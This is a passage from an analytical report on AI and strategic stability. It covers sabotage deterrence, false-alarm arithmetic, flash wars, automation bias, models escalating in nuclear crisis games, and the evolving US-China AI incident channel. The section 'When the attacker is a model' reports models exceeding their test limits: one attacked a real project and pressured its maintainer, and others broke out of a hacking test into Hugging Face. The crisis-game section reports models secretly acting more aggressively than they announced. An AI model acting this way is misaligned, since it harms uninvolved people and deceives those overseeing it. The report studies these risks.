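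Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never specified how destructive, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar argument about Russian aircraft. There is no exact rule for when a NATO country will shoot them down, but they would probably intrude more often if they were always safe.

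These comparisons are only partly convincing. A country knows when its power grid has failed, and it knows where an aircraft on its radar is. In both cases the doubt is about the response. With AI, a government may not know whether its rival has done the forbidden thing, and a vague rule adds to that uncertainty.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), the first RAND critics of the idea, feared in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that each side would scrutinise the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The KGB set an uncomfortable precedent in the early 1980s, when it searched for signs of a nuclear attack and rewarded officers for finding them.

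### Should data centres be easy or hard to attack?

The proposals conflict most directly over whether to protect data centres. MAIM works only if data centres remain vulnerable, so its supporters advise against defences that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney explains that part of the reasoning is that a frightened state can stop a project without firing missiles if cyberattacks work well. Hendrycks and Khoja think a weaker AI power such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals by other means.

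Burdette and Demelash recommend the opposite in the passages that Clark quotes. They want dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack would be harder to carry out and achieve less. If this lowered the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 20% in the calculation at the start, the attack would be worth 8 points instead of 20, and the leaders would hold back despite their mistaken beliefs about the rival. Protection can therefore prevent an attack even when nobody has found or corrected the errors behind it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, because it would help whatever course the technology takes.

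A government may mistake a rival's defences for proof of aggression, which is the central error in the spiral model. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardened its AI projects despite intermediate sabotage and demands for negotiation, others would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But a state that had just suffered sabotage would have an obvious defensive reason to protect itself.

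Hardening also takes years, and a rival that expects to lose its chance to attack may strike before the work is finished. This is a reason to start early, while few leaders think superintelligence is imminent, and to explain the purpose of the work.

Mazarr would combine protection with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. His plan also depends on superintelligence arriving in many uneven steps, with no single moment when one country gains everything. He reads most reports as suggesting that Chinese experts already see the contest as gradual, and that neither government yet fears it is about to lose. If he is right, preventive attack is unlikely for now. But a gradual process can still be fast, and leaders could become afraid long before they had good evidence of a sudden change.

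### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals can do, what they want or where their limits are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker move to AGI would shorten this period, provided governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and signs of how much computing power each developer uses. She also hopes that AGI could help governments simulate a crisis and see how a rival would interpret their actions.

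Her argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose the ambiguous period carries a 2% risk of war each year. Over ten years the total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the period lasts only three years, the total is about 6%. In this example, moving faster therefore lowers the total risk unless it raises the yearly risk above about 6.5%, more than three times the original level.

Speed would probably raise the risk a great deal. Burdette and Demelash found that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect rapid change. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Kreps, argues that competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and that AI companies are already doing so. Speed also leaves less time to correct a false alarm.

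The historical comparison doesn't fully support Kreps either. By September 1961, American leaders had learned from satellites that they were ahead in missiles, yet the Cuban missile crisis came a year later. Knowing the number of Soviet missiles did not let them predict that Khrushchev would put some in Cuba.

Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so she was comparing a fast race with decades of uncertainty. AI's rapid progress in 2026 makes that long wait look less likely, so there is less to gain by shortening it. Her condition about transparency is more useful, because transparency would reduce miscalculation at any speed. But she concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage.

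### Accidents that look like sabotage

States that expect sabotage will look for it whenever something breaks. A training run may fail because of faulty chips, corrupted data or a programming error, and a skilled saboteur would try to imitate these causes. This makes it hard to establish who or what caused a failure and whether it was deliberate. Mueller notes that a large missile strike would be obvious, but cyberattacks and quiet sabotage might stay hidden, which makes them hard to deter by threatening punishment.

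Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because sabotage stops a project whoever carried it out. They are right about the damage, but their escalation ladder also relies on small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If the sabotage passes for a hardware fault, the rival receives no warning. Worse, the victim of an ordinary fault may conclude that somebody has sabotaged it and begun to escalate. Delaney suggests that China might claim to have tampered with an American model, and that the United States might then stop trusting the model for sensitive work even if the claim was false.

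Experienced people disagree about how to act on uncertain evidence. A report in The Republic of Agora (2025) describes war games about cyberattacks. In the game involving Russia, one private security firm was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, another blamed activist hackers, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had not reached a conclusion. The doubt made most responses slower and more tentative. But because the attack was severe, some participants were willing to accuse Russia publicly and begin retaliating without complete certainty.

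Real outages in November 2026 showed how quickly separate failures can seem to form a pattern. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The cluster drew attention to AI, but the government and the companies told the Associated Press that they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure.

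Clusters of outages happen by chance more often than people tend to expect. If outages big enough for the national news happened at random, averaging three every two weeks, about one week a year would have five or more. The November outages may also have had a shared, innocent cause. The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and that hurried repairs can cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such a repair. When many organisations are making the same kind of repair, several failures in one week are weaker evidence of an attack than if each had a separate cause.

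No rival was threatening the United States that week. If the same outages had come during a confrontation over Taiwan, an agency would have had to tell the president within hours whether China had grounded American flights. Officials would probably have found the innocent explanation, but nobody could have guaranteed that they would find it in time.

### When the attacker is a model

An AI agent can also carry out a real attack that no government ordered. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute later wrote that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after learning that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often called such an attack harmful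 when testers asked about it separately.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed a comparable case. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, models taking a test of hacking skills found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a popular online community for AI developers, to complete their assigned task.

If the software in the British test had belonged to a Chinese ministry, investigators there might have traced the attack to a British government agency using an American model with its safeguards off. Those facts would have been consistent with a deliberate operation by two allies. The true explanation, that the model had gone beyond what its testers intended, would have sounded like an excuse. This would have been accidental escalation, but the Chinese government would have seen a hostile act by a government agency.

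The institute could have tried to prove its innocence by sharing the test's instructions and the record of what the model did. But a rival might suspect that evidence supplied by the accused was fake, and some of it would reveal how the agency tests for dangerous abilities. An embarrassing public admission is somewhat more persuasive. Anthropic, for example, called its own model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the institute published its investigation in October, about three months after the test. India took two days to admit that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and even that delay would have been dangerously long in a crisis.

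A state that sabotages a rival could blame a runaway AI agent, and the lie becomes more believable as governments learn of more genuine incidents. The possibility of such a lie also makes honest explanations less convincing.

### How often would an alarm be false?

A rough example shows why most sabotage alarms would probably be mistaken. Suppose a country's AI industry has 1,000 serious failures a year, 5 of them caused by sabotage. Investigators use a test that raises an alarm for 90% of sabotage cases and 5% of ordinary failures. These numbers are invented, but the test is good by most standards.

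| | Failures in a year | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage** | 5 | 4.5 |
| **Ordinary failures** | 995 | about 50 |
| **All** | 1,000 | about 54 |

Only about 8% of the alarms are correct. For 90% to be correct, the test would have to raise a false alarm for no more than about one in 2,000 ordinary failures.

A government that misjudges how common sabotage is will also misjudge how likely each alarm is to be right. If it believes that 50 of the 1,000 failures are sabotage, it will give an alarm an almost even chance of being right, when the true chance is one in twelve. A doctrine such as MAIM could therefore do harm even if nobody acts on it, because officials who know that their rival has planned for sabotage will assume that more of their own failures are the rival's work.

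Some false alarms would also occur during crises. If fifty a year occur at random, a week-long crisis has roughly a 60% chance of including at least one. People already expecting an attack would think the alarm's timing was deliberate.

Independent checks are the best remedy. A second, equally accurate test using different evidence would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to about 62%, and a third would raise it to about 97%. Some real sabotage would be missed, however, since all three tests would flag only about 3.6 of the 5 cases. The checks also have to be independent of each other, as the satellite and radar data that exposed the false alarm of November 1979 were. Three analysts reading the same computer logs provide much less protection, because a skilled intruder or a single fault may have corrupted those logs.

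### Visibility, time and the pull of acting first

The four questions set out at the beginning have different answers for a preventive attack and for an accident that looks like sabotage. On visibility, a state considering a preventive attack has to judge a rival's models without being able to run them or enter the laboratories that hold them. A state whose own system has failed can examine that system, but it cannot see the rival's intention or the records of a foreign agent that may have caused the damage.

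A government that suspects sabotage should usually have time to check. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, although another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Officers in 1983 had to worry that missiles would land within minutes, but a government can spend a week investigating a ruined training run without adding to the damage from the accident itself.

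Accidents and attacks are hard to tell apart, whichever has occurred. An open missile strike would leave little doubt about who had launched it, but a state trying to stop a rival's AI would probably begin with something covert. The rival would then have to work out whether it had suffered an attack or a fault, when both could be happening at once.

The two cases differ most clearly in what a leader gains by acting first. A leader who believes a rival is about to achieve permanent dominance sees an enormous gain in striking early, though that belief may be wrong. A leader whose data centre has failed gains very little by retaliating quickly, and would become the aggressor if the failure turned out to be an accident. Spare computing capacity makes it easier to wait, because the country can keep working while investigators look for the cause.

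That patience could disappear if both situations arose together. Suppose an American laboratory's most important training run failed just as officials became convinced that China was close to superintelligence. They might think China had caused the failure to delay them while it finished, and waiting for an investigation would seem to increase the risk of losing. Chinese leaders, knowing they had done nothing, would see American forces preparing to retaliate and might think the accusation was a pretext. The two governments would then have the most need for the incident channel they agreed to in September, but would find it hardest to believe each other's messages.

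## AI advice and automation in a military crisis

Armed forces already use AI to help them choose targets. One such system, the Maven Smart System, combines images and other battlefield data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days to arrive.

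AI advice and automation can speed up military decisions, which helps when a commander is right but leaves less time to intervene when the commander is wrong. Automated systems may act before anyone can check them, or people may check a wrong recommendation and still follow it. Even if a government notices its mistake at once, its rival may not be able to tell whether anyone ordered the act.

### Flash wars

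On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. American regulators traced this "flash crash" to a nervous market and one large seller, whose computer program was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders' programs then passed the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. The exchange's safeguards paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

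In a flash war, two countries' automated systems would react to each other faster than commanders can follow. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) compares this to a stock-market flash crash. For example, an air-defence system might mistake a drone's swerve for an attack and fire, and the other country's system might then automatically strike the launcher. Leaders would have approved the rules but not the particular act, so the escalation would fall somewhere between inadvertent and accidental.

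If two opposing automated systems each answer an attack with 1.2 times the force they have just met, the force grows about sixfold after ten responses. That takes ten seconds if each response takes one second, and five hours if an officer spends half an hour approving each one. If each system answers with 0.8 times the force, the force shrinks to about a tenth of its original level at either speed. The escalation therefore comes from the response rules, and speed leaves people no chance to notice that the rules are bad.

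Armed forces, like stock-trading firms, keep their programs secret, so nobody can test how rival programs will behave together. But a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, as American exchanges did in 2010. Two states have no authority above them that can halt their programs, and military losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trades take a fraction of a second, while ships, aircraft and most missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets. Governments can also require a person to approve any large attack. The comparison therefore fits cyber operations and short-range air defence best, and fits an invasion or a nuclear strike poorly.

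*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that hardly anyone had tested the fear of flash wars. It also argues that software trained on past events would rarely predict war, because wars are rare, and that no senior leader would hand every decision to an algorithm. The point about rarity applies to software that warns of war, but an air-defence system only has to decide whether one object is hostile. Leaders also wouldn't have to hand over every decision, since a flash war could start from many small ones they had delegated.

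### When people trust the wrong advice

Giving a person the final decision helps only if that person rejects bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to ignore a reliable machine.

Relying too much on automated systems and rejecting their correct output have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three allied airmen in two accidents that began partly with errors in the system's automated identification of aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) says the crews usually left the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and her co-authors write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian,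 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn measured such reliance by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then heard a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser was well tested.

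Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A moderate amount may therefore make people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had also identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 50% for guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice from a well-tested program.

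Kahn and her co-authors later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the civilians 11.6%. (The paper's summary statistics give 14% and 23%, which is a similar ratio.)

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. In the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, possibly because of their training.

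Skill may explain part of the difference, since the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the civilians only 52%. But in the larger survey, each extra correct practice round lowered the chance of a change by only about one percentage point, so skill probably explains only a small part. A greater limitation is that the cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for course credit, with no lives at stake.

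Better AI will not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these mistakes with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 100 of 10,000 cases and its wary users catch 90 of the errors, so 10 get through. An improved version is wrong in only 50 cases, but its users trust it more and catch only half of the errors, so 25 get through.

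### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have also tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act when they make the decisions themselves. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each run eight fictional countries through three scenarios, ten times per scenario. All five tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models more aggressive.

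In 2025, Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested newer models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so badly hurt their scores.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, then moved from abstract games to nuclear crises. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels in the 14 times it led a country.

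| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

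These rates do not estimate what would happen in a real crisis. The rules rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and territory usually decided the winner. In some scenarios, the models were also told that their opportunity might not come again. There were only 21 games, no people played the same game for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

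The more useful result is that a model's behaviour can change easily. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Still, an armed force that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have considered it a cautious adviser.

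The models also misread each other. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but at moderate levels of escalation it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its written reasoning suggests that this was deliberate, but GPT-5.2 took it for a mistake caused by "poor self-calibration".

### Nobody may know who gave the order

In Payne's games, each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. Only the model that made the move was told of the accident, and its opponent saw just the result. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

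An opponent that treated every nuclear move as deliberate would usually have been right. But only one of the three cases of all-out nuclear war was deliberate, and that was Gemini's. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and reached all-out war by accident. (Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two as GPT-5.2's choices, which contradicts its main text.) Because leaders seldom choose the most extreme acts, accidents can make up a larger share of them. An opponent would therefore have been most likely to misjudge GPT-5.2's intentions when the stakes were highest.

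A real accident can also be used to support a deliberate act. In one game, Claude reasoned that its opponent would see an earlier accident as part of a plan, which would make Claude's next, deliberate nuclear threat more convincing.

People may escalate simply because they do not know how a rival uses AI. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. All faced a nuclear-armed rival with AI in its armed forces, but only one group knew how capable that AI was. When the rival launched widespread conventional attacks, the group without this information responded with significantly stronger conventional strikes. The rival's moves were scripted, so its AI never made a mistake. Uncertainty about the AI was enough to change the players' response.

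The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. That is mildly reassuring, but with about 15 people in each group, the researchers could have reliably detected only a very large difference.

### How AI could help

CSIS argues that AI could make a crisis safer by making better sense of intelligence, which would reduce uncertainty and so support deterrence. The players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, while the other group chose it four times, because they expected the rival's systems to notice it. In 1950, China's warnings over Korea were too subtle for Washington. An AI system that picked out such warnings from thousands of reports might have prevented a war if officials had believed it.

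AI could also check alarms faster. Officers needed several minutes to dismiss the false alarm of November 1979, but software could compare a warning with satellite and radar data in seconds and leave leaders more time to think. Like human officers, the software would need data from independent sensors, and someone would still have to doubt a warning that looked technically sound, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

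Evidence is mixed on whether AI would judge more calmly than people. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one of Payne's scenarios, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude predicted its opponents' moves well in open-ended games, with an average error of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out war. But models that forecast well failed when a deadline changed their opponent's behaviour. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

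Calm is not always safer, either. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they feel no horror at them. Using AI to check a warning, where people can compare its answer with other evidence, is therefore easier to defend than using it to advise on whether to strike.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The pledge covered only that decision, which neither country had an obvious reason to hand to a machine.

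Two years later, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An automated gun that protects a ship from missiles would fall under the first version but probably not the second.

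"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said in September that the two presidents had agreed to use the term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government looking for a loophole could use the term's usual, stricter meaning and say that its current systems are not super intelligence.

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in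 charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Outsiders can check what each government has said and whether its published military rules require human approval, but not what software runs inside a rival's command network. Even if they could inspect that software, a state could change it soon afterward. It is also hard to verify that the humans involved exercise real judgment. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after five seconds satisfies Bessent's wording, but may be showing the automation bias that makes human approval useless.

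A separate declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, deals with this problem more directly. It urges governments to train people to understand the limits of the systems they use. The West Point results suggest that such training might help.

States may also be tempted to give up some human control. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more believable if it is backed by an automated system, because leaders have less chance to back down. A state that wants to look determined could therefore gain by hinting that its machines might act without human approval.

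Keeping the promise may prevent some accidents while making the remaining ones look more deliberate. A rival that believes humans approve every major attack has less reason to accept that any attack was a machine's mistake. Governments would then have a greater need for the planned incident channel.

### What a crisis commander could see and do

A rival's use of AI would be among the hardest things to observe in a crisis. Satellites can photograph missiles and aircraft, but they can't show how work is divided between officers and software. The CSIS players who lacked this information wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to get it. Some feared that the rival would feel pressure to deploy forces in response, but the group decided that the information was worth the risk.

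How long people have to decide depends on the task. A system defending a ship against a missile has seconds, so a person can do little more than switch it on or off. Leaders deciding whether to retaliate against a reported nuclear attack have minutes, with or without AI. Most other decisions in a crisis can wait for hours, unless leaders fear that a rival with faster machines will exploit any delay. Payne's results are another reason to avoid artificial deadlines, since a deadline might change an AI's advice as well as shorten the time for checking it.

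A rival could not easily tell a mistaken strike from an ordered one, because it might suspect that the attacker had altered the software's records. An apology would be more believable if the attacker also shut down the system that had failed, though few commanders would want to do that during a crisis.

AI could also make it more tempting to act first, because forces that depend on networks of sensors and software lose much of their strength if an enemy disables those networks. In the CSIS games, some players who knew about the rival's AI wanted to attack the systems that supported its decisions, hoping to slow the crisis. Others worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its software working from old information and giving even worse advice. CSIS warns that cutting off a rival's information might even set off a "dead hand", a system like the one the Soviet Union built to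 launch its nuclear weapons if an attack had destroyed its leadership. A commander who wants the other side to stay calm may therefore have to leave its sensors and communications working, even if that means giving up some military advantage.

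## Hotlines and the US-China channel for AI incidents

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. Khrushchev sent his final offer over Radio Moscow because a public broadcast was faster than diplomatic channels.

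A crisis channel has to be faster than that. Its message also has to reach someone with the authority to act before that person decides what to do, and they need some reason to believe it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks ahead. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. A channel also helps only if someone uses it, and India did not use its channel with Pakistan when it accidentally fired a missile into the country.

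### What the Cold War lines did

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963. They chose a teleprinter over a telephone because written messages are less likely to be mistranslated or answered hastily. They first used it in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled having to order his staff to extend the line to the White House.

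Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt. Johnson had explained a worrying movement while it was happening, and Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could check his explanation by watching where the aircraft went.

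The hotline also carried threats. On 10 June Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast while his officials pressed Israel to accept a ceasefire, and the fighting ended that day.

In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev used the line to complain to President Richard Nixon that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. His most dangerous message came the next night through the Soviet ambassador, warning that the Soviet Union might have to act alone if the United States would not join it in enforcing the ceasefire. Nixon's advisers met without him and put American forces on alert worldwide, wanting Moscow to notice. A hotline could not have prevented the alarm this caused, because the Americans intended it.

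In the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Both countries had to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, and before certain missile tests. There is little public record of the accident provision being used, and it did not prevent an angry exchange between the two governments over the false alarm of November 1979.

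The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 has a better record. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against two Soviet ships in two days. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required vessels to signal their manoeuvres and had the navies review incidents every year. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones (1985) called it "a quiet success" and found that serious incidents had become rarer. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the improvement, but the navies kept meeting after relations worsened.

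In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. The centres mostly exchange routine notices about missiles and inspections, including more than 25,000 under the New START arms treaty by 2023. This shows that rivals can keep a line open for decades, but it is little evidence of how the line would perform in a crisis. The closest precedent for an AI channel is a 2013 arrangement that added cyber incidents to the centres' work. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but denied any interference, so the exchange did not settle who was responsible.

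### When China did not answer

In 1998, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents. The following May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called an accident. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

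On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, yet for roughly 12 hours nobody in authority returned his calls. China held the crew for 11 days.

The two defence ministries opened their own telephone line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

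Chinese officials distrust hotlines with the United States for several reasons. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, and a reliable hotline would make those patrols safer. Some Chinese officials have compared this to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. Refusing a call is also a way to protest, and answering one may commit an official to a position before the leadership has agreed on it. Xiao observed that Chinese officials often want to establish trust before procedures.

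China does sometimes answer American calls. In October 2020, according to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* (2021), American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to reassure him that none was coming. Li, who already knew Milley, took the call.

In 1999, 2001 and 2023, by contrast, Beijing saw itself as the injured party. An American AI agent breaking into Chinese computers would put it in that position again. The AI channel may therefore work better if it delivers written notices to an always-staffed desk than if it depends on an angry minister answering the phone.

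### From Beijing to Shenzhen

AI came up when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported a plan for a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. The two governments discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai still thought the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

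On 20 September Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

The two governments agreed within a week. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, and the Chinese State Council released its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ only slightly.

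| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| **The dialogue** | The countries "established" it | The countries agree "on the establishment" of it |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **The channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both texts say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both say that the countries agreed to establish the channel, not that they had set one up. The phrase "next exchange" implies that the September talks were the first round. The difference in names could matter later, because "super intelligence" is ambiguous. That ambiguity already weakens the understanding on military AI, and it could also give a government an excuse not to report an incident.

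A week later, Bessent was still saying he planned to propose the notification process, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. He thought Beijing would agree. The governments had apparently decided to have a channel before working out how to run it.

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account so far. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026), and he expected the countries to share methods of testing models before release. Accounts of the speech differ on how far the two sides had got. The Straits Times wrote that they had agreed to establish a direct channel. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists the channel among the things they expected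 to do, but says the dialogue had already begun. Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the countries were "currently establishing" it.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed better communication about AI risks as one result of their earlier meetings. Bessent obtained the statement about human involvement in military decisions, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open. It was also unclear whether the Shenzhen talks were the exchange that both governments had promised for November. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

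### What the governments have not defined

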